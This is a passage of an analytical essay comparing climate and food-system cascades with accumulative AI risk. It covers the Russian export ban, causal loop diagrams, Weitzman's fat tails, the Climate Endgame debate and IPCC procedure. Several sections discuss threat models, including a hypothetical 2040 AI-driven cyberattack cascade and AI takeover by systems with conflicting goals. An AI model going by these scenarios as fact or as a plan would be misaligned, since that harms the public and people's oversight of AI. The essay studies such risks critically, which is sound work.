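Hunt and colleagues claim only that wheat prices "may have been a contributing factor" in the Arab uprisings. In 2015 the economist Marc Bellemare found that rising food prices had increased social unrest around the world between 1990 and 2011, which gives the claim some general support. The timing fits too, since prices were climbing when protests began in Tunisia in December 2010. But wheat was more expensive in early 2008, when Egypt had bread riots and President Hosni Mubarak stayed in power. The protesters of 2011 also had other reasons to act, including police violence, corruption and unemployment. *Interrogating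 the Links between Climate Change, Food Crises and Social Stability* (2022) describes a wider disconnect between theories of climate-driven instability and existing research on food. Higher bread prices plausibly brought more people onto the streets, but nobody can say whether the governments would have survived if prices had not risen.

### Compound, aggregate and cascading risks

Simpson and colleagues, who added response to the determinants of risk, also distinguish three ways risks combine. Drivers compound when they interact, as the heat and the dry soil did. They aggregate when they are independent but happen together, which is probably true of the Russian drought and the wet spring that kept Canadian farmers from planting wheat. Risks cascade when one triggers others, as the harvest failure triggered the ban.

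Pakistan's wheat price rose by 16% in the same period, and Climate Diplomacy attributes an increase in poverty there to Russia's export ban. But Pakistan also had severe floods that summer, and the weather pattern that trapped heat over Russia probably contributed to them. If the floods caused most of the hardship, then the two countries probably suffered from a shared cause, and lifting the ban would have helped Pakistan less than if the ban had been the main cause.

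The framework also sorts risk assessments by how much they include. The simplest kind considers one driver for each determinant, such as drought as the hazard and an export ban as the response. A fuller kind considers several, such as heat and drought together. The most complex kind links separate risks, so a study of food supply would also cover political stability in importing countries. Simpson and colleagues also include interactions that reduce risk. In the European heatwave of 2018, good harvests in the south partly made up for losses in the north. In 2010, trade carried the price shock to Egypt but also reduced the risk there by letting Egypt replace Russian wheat.

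The framework works well as a checklist. A Russian official who used it would have had to list the ban as a source of risk as well as a remedy. But it does not measure how strong any interaction is, so the official could not have used it to work out whether the ban was worth imposing.

### How to read a causal loop diagram

A causal loop diagram shows the links between variables as arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, and a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions. A closed loop of arrows is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero. A change in one variable then feeds back and pushes that variable further in the same direction. If the number is odd, the loop is balancing and counteracts the change.

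The export ban belongs to a reinforcing loop:

- A higher world price makes exporting countries more afraid of shortages at home (+).
- More fear leads to more export restrictions (+).
- More restrictions leave less grain on the world market (−).
- Less grain on the market means a higher price (−).

The two minus signs cancel out. There is also a balancing loop, where a higher price leads farmers to plant more (+), more planting increases supply (+), and more supply lowers the price (−). A government can impose a ban in a day, but a crop takes months to grow, so the price can shoot up before the balancing loop has any effect.

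A reinforcing loop can enlarge a shock and then fade out. Suppose each 10% rise in price leads to restrictions that add another 3%. That 3% leads to another 0.9%, and so on, for a total rise of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14%, which is 1.4 times the original shock. The increase would continue without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before. The figure of 0.3 is realistic, since Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated that governments' attempts to protect their own markets caused almost 30% of the rise in wheat prices between 2006 and 2008.

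In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) used such a diagram to map how climate change could lead to societal collapse through hunger. They looked through about 3,000 publications and kept 41 that used data from 1990 or later: 9 on starvation, 20 on conflict and 12 on emigration. They drew a diagram for each study, then merged some 950 variables and 1,150 links into a single diagram with 39 variables and 105 links. Using software, they counted 32,000 feedback loops in it. Thicker arrows mark links that more studies support, and colours show whether the support comes from statistics, interviews, case studies or computer models.

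The thickness of each arrow represents how often researchers have studied a link, not how strong the link is. When Richards and colleagues merged the studies, they redrew any direct link between world food prices and conflict as a chain running through national prices, access to food and food insecurity. This thickened every arrow in the chain, although the original study might not have measured the steps in between. The diagram also leaves out time, so an effect that takes a week looks the same as one that takes thirty years.

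Richards and colleagues found studies that connect climate change to starvation, conflict and emigration, but none that connect these outcomes to collapse, which is the most important gap in their work. They chose the three outcomes because historians have associated them with the collapse of ancient societies, and no modern society has collapsed in the same sense.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm as a diagram

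Kasirzadeh calls her scenario for 2040 the "perfect storm MISTER", after the harms it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may not recover.

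The table turns the main steps into arrows.

| Link | Sign | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content → trust in information | − | Some: in a 2020 experiment, deepfakes made people less certain what was true, which lowered their trust in news on social media |
| Attackers' abilities → blackouts | + | Some: hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, but only for hours |
| Blackouts → economic losses | + | Strong for blackouts that last hours or days |
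| Blackouts → riots | + | Mixed: New York had widespread looting in its 1977 blackout and very little in 2003 |
| Trust → speed of recovery | + | Some: countries with more trust had fewer COVID-19 infections, though this is only a correlation |
| Economic crisis → war | + | Disputed: the Depression helped the Nazis to power, but the crash of 2008 led to no comparable war |
| War → permanent collapse | + | None from modern societies |

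The scenario also contains a reinforcing loop. Riots slow repairs (−), slower repairs prolong the blackout (−), and a longer blackout causes more riots (+). Whether this loop fades out or keeps growing depends on its strength, which nobody has measured.

She says much less about balancing loops. In April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, but engineers restored it within about a day, and there was no mass disorder. Repair crews, backup generators and help from neighbouring grids all counteract a blackout. The accumulative hypothesis holds only if AI has weakened these too, which the scenario mostly assumes.

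The trigger is also too large. Under the hypothesis, a modest shock should be enough, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test would be to take a shock that countries have already survived, such as the Iberian blackout, and work out what would have to be different for them not to recover.

### Software flaws and hurried repairs

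A smaller chain of shocks can run through software. AI finds flaws, organisations hurry to install patches to fix them, and a hurried patch can itself cause a failure. The case on threat multipliers covered the evidence that AI finds flaws. Evidence for the later links comes mainly from older incidents that did not involve AI.

In December 2021 a critical flaw became public in Log4j, a free software component that a vast number of programs used to record their activity. The government of Quebec took nearly 4,000 websites offline as a precaution, although it had no sign of a break-in. The volunteers who maintained Log4j quickly released a fix, but it was incomplete, and they issued several more versions that month. Organisations that had hurried to install the first one had to update again.

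Quebec, like the Russian grain traders, acted on what it expected to happen. But the export ban protected Russia while harming other countries, whereas patching a server protects its owner and also makes it harder for criminals to use the server against others.

An update can also cause an outage directly. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. More flaws and less testing would multiply this danger. Suppose a company installs 20 patches a year and tests them well enough that one in 1,000 causes an outage. It can expect 0.02 outages a year. If it has to install 200 patches and haste raises the failure rate to one in 200, it can expect one outage a year, 50 times as many. Companies could check whether this is happening by comparing their outage rates in the days after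 urgent patches with those at other times. Several outages in a busy month of patching would not be enough evidence, because unrelated failures can also fall close together. Simpson and colleagues would call such a cluster an aggregate.

### Regulating AI as a complex system

A complex system has many parts whose interactions make the behaviour of the whole hard to predict. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that AI fits this description. For example, many products rely on the same underlying model, so one defect can appear in all of them at once. Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators intervene early and on a large scale, keep adjusting their rules as they learn, and act on weaker evidence than they would usually require. A regulator might tighten a safety standard after the interim results of a test for dangerous capabilities,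 without waiting for the final ones.

Their main argument for acting early is that delay multiplies harm that spreads from system to system, while the cost of an early safeguard often grows by only a fixed amount each day. Suppose a failure would do one unit of damage on the first day and twice as much each day after that, and a safeguard costs 5 units a day. If there is a 1% chance that the failure is real, the expected total damage overtakes the total cost of the safeguard on day 13, when it reaches 82 units against 65. If the chance is 10%, it does so on day 9. A tenfold difference in probability moves the date by only four days, so regulators who face fast-spreading harm have good reason not to wait for a precise estimate.

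The Russian ban is an awkward example for this argument. The government acted early, on a large scale and with incomplete information, and its action spread harm to other countries. CrowdStrike's update was also meant to protect the computers it crashed. The harm from an intervention can multiply too, especially when it changes many connected systems at once. There is still a case for early action, but it is stronger for measures that people can introduce in stages and reverse. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, it might have crashed only 85,000. The company has since adopted staged releases.

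Adjusting rules as evidence comes in is sensible but may not be enough. In 2011 the G20 countries set up the Agricultural Market Information System, which shares data on harvests and stocks so that governments are less likely to panic. Even so, more than 20 countries restricted food exports after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They had better information than in 2010, but each government had a reason to look after its own voters first. Kolt and colleagues prefer open-ended standards to detailed rules because nobody can foresee every failure. That is reasonable for a single regulator, but where many governments or companies respond to the same shock, some firm commitments made in advance, such as a promise to honour existing contracts, would probably do more to stop those responses from reinforcing each other.

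Kolt and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for intervention to later research. Their most usable idea is that risk depends heavily on how connected an AI system is to everything else, because regulators can partly measure those connections before anything goes wrong. Regulators could ask what share of a country's hospitals or banks depends on the same AI model, and how long each could manage without it. Egypt's trade ministry could have asked the same questions about wheat before 2010, when half of Egypt's wheat imports came from one country.

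## Climate Endgame and the study of worst cases

The Russian heatwave of 2010 raised bread prices and may have helped to bring down governments, but it did not come close to ending civilisation. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues argue that climate scientists have barely studied whether climate change could, and they propose a research programme on the worst cases. Their critics answered that climate research already paid too much attention to extremes. The dispute matters for AI because the accumulative pathway also ends in a worst case that nobody has observed.

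### Definitions and research questions

Because the usual definition of existential risk is so ambiguous, Kemp and colleagues offered working definitions that mostly refer to temperatures and deaths.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3°C or more by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The chance of losing at least 10% of the world's population, with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within a given period |
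| Global catastrophic risk | The same, for a loss of 25% |
| Extinction risk | The chance of human extinction within a given period |
| Endgame territory | Combinations of warming and social fragility probable enough to make climate change a significant contributor to extinction risk |

With 8.3 billion people alive, the 10% and 25% population-loss thresholds correspond to about 830 million and 2.1 billion deaths. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% as a loss with a historical precedent and 25% as an unprecedented one, and they accept that both figures are partly arbitrary.

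Kemp and colleagues' programme has four questions. Could climate change cause mass extinctions? How could it kill or sicken very large numbers of people? How vulnerable are societies to cascades that it sets off, such as wars or financial crises? And how can researchers combine the answers with what they know about other global dangers? For the last, they suggest adapting the models that economists built to understand the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and running standard disaster scenarios through them.

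*Climate Endgame* also describes "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, a country whose fields have become too hot for wheat can import grain in normal years, but its people could starve if a nuclear war stopped trade. This is close to the accumulative pathway, because the earlier damage matters mainly when something else goes wrong.

Four regions grow 87% of the world's maize. Kemp and colleagues cite an estimate that the yearly chance of these regions losing more than 10% of their production is 7% at 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and 86% at 4°C. A loss like that would probably cause a much larger price shock than the one in 2010. But much more would have to go wrong after a bad harvest for two billion people to die, and most of the proposed research concerns the steps between.

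### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

The claim that researchers neglect high warming relies partly on text mining. In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) used software to search IPCC reports published between 2013 and 2019 for temperatures written in the form "3 °C". They compared each temperature's share of the mentions with the probability of that much warming if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million, a level that many scenarios pass by 2100.

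| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10% |
| 6°C or more | 10% | Under 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, partly because governments had asked for a special report on that target. A follow-up by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, covered every assessment up to April 2022. It found that the first four assessments covered warming above and below 2°C about equally, but in the sixth, only 14% of mentions were of warming above 2°C.

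Kemp and colleagues give several reasons why worst-case climate change is understudied. Researchers study the temperatures that governments have adopted as targets. Climate scientists also tend to favor less dramatic conclusions, and the IPCC's need for consensus may reinforce their caution. Studies of how risks interact are harder.

The method is crude because the software counts temperatures regardless of what they refer to. One IPCC report mentioned 8°C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature that suits salmon. When Jehn and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that 70% to 90% of mentions up to 4°C referred to global warming, compared with only 10% to 40% of those above 4°C. This error inflates the count for high temperatures, so the results understate how neglected they are.

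A more serious problem is that a report can mention 1.5°C often because it is a political target, even if it contains little research on that level of warming. Readers of the follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this point, and one suggested checking how many mentions appeared near phrases such as "Paris Agreement". The probabilities, taken from a 2015 book by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, are also debatable because they describe eventual warming, which can take centuries, whereas most studies of climate impacts stop at 2100.

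### The objection that extremes already dominate

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, counted mentions of emission scenarios instead of temperatures. A scenario is a storyline about population, energy and policy that produces a path of emissions for climate models. The most extreme in common use were RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, both named after a radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Together they made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. Pielke (2022) made the argument at greater length in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* and estimated that researchers were publishing 20 studies a day using these two scenarios.

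Both counts can be correct. A study of wheat yields under RCP8.5 describes a world more than 4°C warmer, but it may name the scenario without including the figure "4 °C". The objection is therefore right that climate scientists have not ignored high warming. *Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls the number of scenario mentions a poor measure of research on catastrophe. This is also right, because a thousand studies of wheat yields under RCP8.5 would not show whether exporters would ban sales or importing governments would fall.

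In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), the climate scientist Nigel Arnell said he thought there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues recognised in *Climate Endgame*, but that most covered direct impacts rather than cascades. A review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, which Kemp and colleagues cite, is better evidence than either count. Only 189, or 9%, specifically discussed more extreme health impacts or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. The research gap therefore seems to concern social consequences more than temperature.

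Burgess and colleagues also warned that predictions of doom can do harm. Forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Kemp and colleagues replied that the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, encouraged disarmament. Pielke disputes this, quoting the historian Lawrence Badash, who found that the Reagan administration claimed to be preventing nuclear winter by building more weapons. Governments can evidently use a frightening forecast to support almost any policy, so researchers should test such forecasts carefully, but they need not avoid making them.

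### Five layers of risk

Kemp and colleagues also replied that catastrophe does not require high emissions. They listed five layers where something could go disastrously wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, society's fragility, and people's reactions. If each layer independently has a 1% chance of a catastrophic outcome, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

Pielke called this a simple mathematical mistake and said the chances should be multiplied, which gives 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Both calculations are correct, but Kemp and colleagues' applies if one layer failing is enough for catastrophe, while Pielke's applies if all five have to fail. If catastrophe required at least two layers to fail, the chance would be about 0.1%.

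The main disagreement is about how many layers have to go wrong. One seems too few, since very high emissions would do little harm if the climate barely responded, but requiring all five seems too strict, since a fragile society might collapse under moderate warming. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the layers also affect each other. Severe impacts can make a society more fragile, for example, so several failures together are more likely than they would be if the layers were independent.

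### The end of the highest-emission scenario

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) designed new scenarios for the next generation of climate models, replacing those that Burgess and colleagues had criticised. They concluded that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have grown more slowly. Many people attributed this conclusion to the IPCC, which pointed out that it only assesses such research and does not own the scenarios.

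Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old extreme | 4.7°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| New high scenario, in which countries abandon climate policies | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| New medium scenario, with policies frozen at 2025 levels | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |

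The median warming under the old extreme scenario, SSP5-8.5, is above the top of the new high scenario's range, which supports Burgess and colleagues on emissions. But SSP5-8.5 was never a forecast, so the 1.8°C gap between it and the new medium scenario does not measure how much warming climate policy has prevented. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) says that modellers chose RCP8.5, the predecessor of SSP5-8.5, from near the 90th percentile of scenarios without new climate policy, and that many people then wrongly treated it as business as usual. The paper estimates that progress on policy and technology has lowered expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C.

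Kemp and colleagues were right that lower emissions could still lead to high temperatures. In the medium scenario, Hausfather puts the chance of 4°C of warming at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150. In the high scenario, the chance of reaching 5°C by 2150 is about 20%. Most studies have ended their analysis at 2100 and so miss much of the danger.

These figures also complicate the definition of extreme climate change. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at 3°C partly because it is well above the agreed targets and partly because the risk of self-amplifying warming rises there. But current policies lead to about 2.9°C, so the chance of "extreme" warming is nearly one half. Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* complains that advocates responded to better forecasts by moving the threshold of catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C. The complaint is too broad, since 3°C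 could still do enormous damage, but a threshold near the central forecast is a poor way to pick out worst cases.

### Is climate change an existential risk?

*Climate Endgame* gives no probability that climate change will end civilisation or cause extinction, but it argues that the possibility is plausible enough to study. Toby Ord's personal judgement in 2020 was that climate change had about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, compared with one in ten for AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones.

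Burgess and colleagues think people will probably keep getting richer even in a fairly pessimistic future. Projections of economic damage at 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming range from about 2% to 15% of the world's output in 2100, while income per person is projected to more than double in most countries. If income doubled and climate change then reduced it by 15%, people would still have 1.7 times as much as before.

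This is good evidence against the idea that moderate warming will directly make everyone poor. It is weaker evidence against collapse, because the economic models behind such projections usually assume long-term growth and so cannot show that growth would survive a war or a breakdown of trade. Kemp and colleagues therefore reject these projections as a guide to extreme risk, but have no alternative estimate. Richards and colleagues' diagram of hunger and conflict also lacked evidence for its last step, to collapse.

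"Existential risk factor" therefore describes climate change better than "existential risk". There is little evidence that climate change could destroy humanity by itself. It could well make nuclear war more likely or recovery from a pandemic harder, although nobody has measured by how much.

Kasirzadeh's comparison can still hold given this conclusion, because small emissions add up to serious damage. But climate change then supports only the first half of her hypothesis about AI, that small contributions accumulate. It cannot show that accumulated damage ends in permanent collapse, because nobody has established that climate change would end that way.

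### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some economists think a very unlikely catastrophe can dominate climate policy. The best-known argument for this is Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which examines what happens to cost-benefit analysis when a probability distribution has a fat tail. Economists calculate an expected loss by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results, which works only if the sum is finite.

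A simple case shows how it can fail. Let x be the size of a shock, on a scale where the smallest shock is 1. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than x is 1/xᵃ (a power law with exponent a) and a shock of size x causes damage xᵏ. Expected damage is then a ÷ (a − k) if a is greater than k, and infinite otherwise. The table shows how much each range of shock sizes adds to expected damage when a = 3.

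| Size of shock | Probability | Added damage if k = 2 | If k = 3 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 87.5% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 10.9% | 0.75 | 2.1 | 6 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.4% | 0.38 | 2.1 | 12 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.17% | 0.19 | 2.1 | 24 |
| All sizes | 100% | 3 | Infinite | Infinite |

Each time the size doubles, shocks become eight times rarer. If damage rises fourfold with each doubling (k = 2), larger shocks add less and less to the total, which settles at 3. If damage rises sixteenfold (k = 4), larger shocks add more and more. Under a bell curve, their contribution would eventually shrink for any value of k, because the probability of a very large shock falls faster than any power of its size rises.

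One of Weitzman's two reasons to expect a fat tail in the climate case was the effect of feedbacks. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks of total strength g raise this to 1.2 ÷ (1 − g), which is 3°C if g is 0.6, 4°C if it is 0.7, 6°C if it is 0.8, and 12°C if it is 0.9. Equal errors in g therefore produce much larger errors on the hot side than on the cool side.

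His more general reason is that people have to learn the shape of a distribution from limited data. Suppose a researcher knows the average of a quantity that follows a bell curve and has estimated its spread from ten observations. If the estimate is exactly right, the chance that the next value lies more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. But the true spread may be larger. Allowing for this gives a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail, and raises the chance to about one in 3,700. More data would make the tail thinner, but no finite number of observations would make the distribution a bell curve.

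An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one. In a common formula, someone with a tenth of the income values it 100 times as much. Weitzman applied the fat tail to the logarithm of future consumption, so each extra unit of shock cuts consumption by the same proportion. If each unit halves consumption, the formula makes an extra dollar four times as valuable after one unit and about a million times as valuable after ten. This value grows exponentially with the size of the shock, while the probability of large shocks falls only as a power law, so the expected value of an extra dollar to future people is infinite whatever the exponent a.

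Taken literally, this dismal theorem means that people today should give up almost everything to leave slightly more for the future. Weitzman did not recommend that. He made the answer finite by putting a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, much as governments put a value on preventing one death. But when the tail is fat enough, that limit becomes the most important number in the analysis, and nobody can observe it. In the table's example with k = 4, expected damage is 37 if damage stops growing at a shock of size 10, and 397 if it stops at size 100. With k = 2, the same change raises expected damage only from 2.8 to 2.98.

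### Nordhaus's criticism

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, thought the theorem was valid but rarely applied. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) showed that a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. He applied the power law to consumption itself instead of its logarithm, so the result depends on how two exponents compare, as in the simple case above. In that notation, the expected loss is finite in his example with a = 2.5 and k = 1.5, and infinite in his example with a = 2 and k = 2.5. The choice between applying the power law to consumption and applying it to the logarithm is therefore crucial, but there is very little evidence to guide it.

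He also objected to the idea that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Weitzman's formula implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

Nordhaus then looked for evidence of a sufficiently fat tail. He argued that the climates of the distant past set a fairly high but secure upper limit on climate sensitivity, and that past collapses in national consumption were not extreme enough for the theorem to apply. He concluded that there was no "loaded gun" in the evidence so far. The economic evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from countries that survived their disasters and kept records, so it cannot show how likely a disaster with no survivors is.

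His most useful objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. A government needs to know how much an action would reduce the expected loss, and that reduction can be finite even if the expected loss is infinite. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, for example, they would be irrelevant to the choice between defence programmes.

Weitzman (2011) replied that he cared more about the basic ideas than about the particular form of the theorem. He argued that economists should not assume that, in the tail, probabilities always fall faster than damage rises. This weaker claim survives the criticism, although some of his original numbers now look outdated. He inferred from 22 studies that climate sensitivity had a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C. The climate model that Hausfather used, which matches the IPCC's latest assessment, gives a 5% chance that it exceeds 5.1°C.

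A different approach avoids infinite sums by borrowing from insurance regulation. Insurers in the European Union must hold enough money to keep their chance of failing within a year to at most one in 200. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) proposes that governments likewise decide what chance of the very worst outcome they will accept, then set emissions to match. Governments would not have to put a price on the end of civilisation, though they would still have to estimate small probabilities.

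### Applying Weitzman to AI

A 2026 essay in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, extends this reasoning to AI. The writer, who studies how changes in energy affect workers, cites a later article by Weitzman on fat tails and the cost of carbon emissions. He likens AI to "climate change on steroids" because the risk is global and possibly irreversible, and may arrive within years instead of decades. He does not know how likely a catastrophe is but thinks even a small chance justifies legislation.

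Weitzman's point about limited data applies strongly to AI. Climate scientists can study ice ages and warm periods from millions of years ago, but nobody has observed a superintelligent system. Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction range from almost zero to more than one half, and relevant observations are too few to narrow that range much.

The rest of the argument is harder to apply to AI, which has no formulas like those that connect emissions to warming and, at least crudely, to economic loss. There are therefore no exponents to compare.

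Nordhaus's objection about policy is also more serious here. Weitzman's formula allows infinite losses but only finite benefits, so no benefit from AI could outweigh even a tiny chance of ruin. But refusing to build AI also leaves some chance of ruin, perhaps from a pandemic that AI could have helped stop. If both options have an infinite expected loss, the theorem cannot rank them. The essay's recommendations, such as clear rules for AI developers and better insurance for displaced workers, do not need the theorem. They make sense if they would noticeably reduce a serious risk at a reasonable cost.

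### Ten moderate harms with a shared cause

The essay's examples of catastrophe include mass unemployment and widespread infrastructure failures as well as extinction. A society might survive mass unemployment or infrastructure failures alone, but several such harms at once could overwhelm it. How likely they are to occur together depends heavily on whether they share a cause.

Suppose AI could cause ten moderate harms, each with a 10% chance of happening in a given decade. If they are independent, the chance of five or more happening is 0.16%. Now suppose the harms share a cause that has a 10% chance of occurring. It raises the probability of each harm to 55%, and without it the probability is 5%. Each harm still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. But the chance of five or more happening is now about 7.4%, roughly 45 times as high.

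| Number of harms in the decade | Independent harms | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 53.9% |
| At least three | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| At least five | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| At least eight | 0.00004% | 1.0% |

The expected number of harms is one whether or not they share a cause, so someone who studied each harm separately would see no difference. Decades with no harms are more common when there is a shared cause, which could make the situation look safer than it is.

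The mechanism here resembles Weitzman's, although the result is not a fat tail in his strict sense because the number of harms can never exceed ten. He averaged over possible spreads because nobody knew the true one, and here the average is over worlds with and without the shared cause. In both cases, averaging makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they would be in a single typical case. Credit-rating agencies made a related mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they underestimated how many American mortgages could fail together if house prices fell across the country.

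For AI, the shared cause might be a flaw in a model that many hospitals, banks and ministries use, or a race that leads every major developer to cut back on testing. The probabilities in the example are invented, and five harms at once would not necessarily cause a collapse. But in the example, if three or more of the ten harms occurred, the chance that the shared cause was present would rise from 10% to about 90%. A regulator who noticed several apparently unrelated AI failures would then have good reason to look for a common source.

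### Which AI risks do researchers neglect?

Kemp and colleagues argue that climate researchers study moderate outcomes and neglect extreme ones. AI research may have the opposite problem, if it concentrates on a sudden takeover and neglects the build-up of moderate harms. The evidence that it does is mixed, though people often claim so.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which dangerous capabilities it tracks most closely. To be tracked this way, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI also removed persuasion from the tracked categories and kept biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A gradual loss of trust in the news would not be instantaneous, and nobody could show that it was irremediable until very late. A company has reasons to focus on harms it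 can test for before release, but such criteria will tend to exclude slow harms.

Researchers have not neglected the moderate harms of AI. In 2025 Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found a great deal of work on practical problems with existing systems, such as making them harder to fool. Their review would have missed some of the writing on AI takeover, much of which appears on forums and in papers without peer review. But in 2024 Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT collected 43 published lists of AI risks, many of them not peer-reviewed. About three-quarters of the lists included social, economic or environmental harms, while only about half included AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones.

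Research on how these harms combine does seem rare. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller examined more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. Ethics researchers do much of the work on harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and safety researchers do much of the work on catastrophe, so few people are well placed to study whether such harms could lead to catastrophe. Co-authorship is only an indirect measure, because researchers can use each other's results without writing papers together.

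The 9% figure from the review of climate and health suggests that climate research has much the same gap. To produce a comparable figure for AI, someone would have to read a sample of papers on job loss, misinformation, surveillance and cyberattacks, and count how many measured the effect of one harm on another. Relying on keywords would be risky, because counting "superintelligence" and counting "bias" would probably lead to opposite conclusions about what the field neglects, just as counting temperatures and counting scenarios did in the climate dispute.

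## The IPCC and the United Nations panel on AI

Ministers don't have time to read and synthesize the research on AI's harms. Governments have relied on the IPCC to do this for climate change since 1988. In August 2025 the United Nations created a similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which published a preliminary report in July 2026. The IPCC is the obvious model for the panel, but the procedures that made the IPCC authoritative also made it slow and cautious, which could be serious faults in a body that has to detect gradual harm.

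### How the IPCC writes its reports

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its three working groups of scientists cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected leaders of each working group choose among them, aiming for a mix of views, regions and experience. The physical science report of 2021 had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

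The rules of the IPCC (2013) then prescribe several steps:

1. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks.
2. The authors revise it, and governments join the experts for a second review of at least eight weeks.
3. The authors finish the report and its summary for policymakers, the short document that most readers see, and governments comment on the summary.
4. Government delegates meet to approve the summary line by line. They accept the full report without discussing each line.

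Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. The 2021 report drew 78,007 comments.

At the approval meeting, a delegate can object to any sentence, and the authors judge whether a proposed change agrees with the full report. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of these meetings, finds that this check limits what delegates can rewrite but does not always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or disappearing. In 2014, for example, governments removed graphs that grouped countries by income from the summary on cutting emissions, because the grouping could have affected which countries would be expected to cut the most. The graphs stayed in the full report.

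### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors express uncertainty on two scales, and the main terms have fixed meanings. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence exists and how well it agrees. Likelihood is the probability of a specific outcome, which authors give when they have the data or models to estimate it.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
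| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

The definitions matter because "likely" is weaker than it sounds. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, 2.5°C to 4°C, leaves up to about a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues found that readers took the terms to be less extreme than the IPCC meant, even when they could look up the definitions, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

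### What line-by-line approval gained and cost

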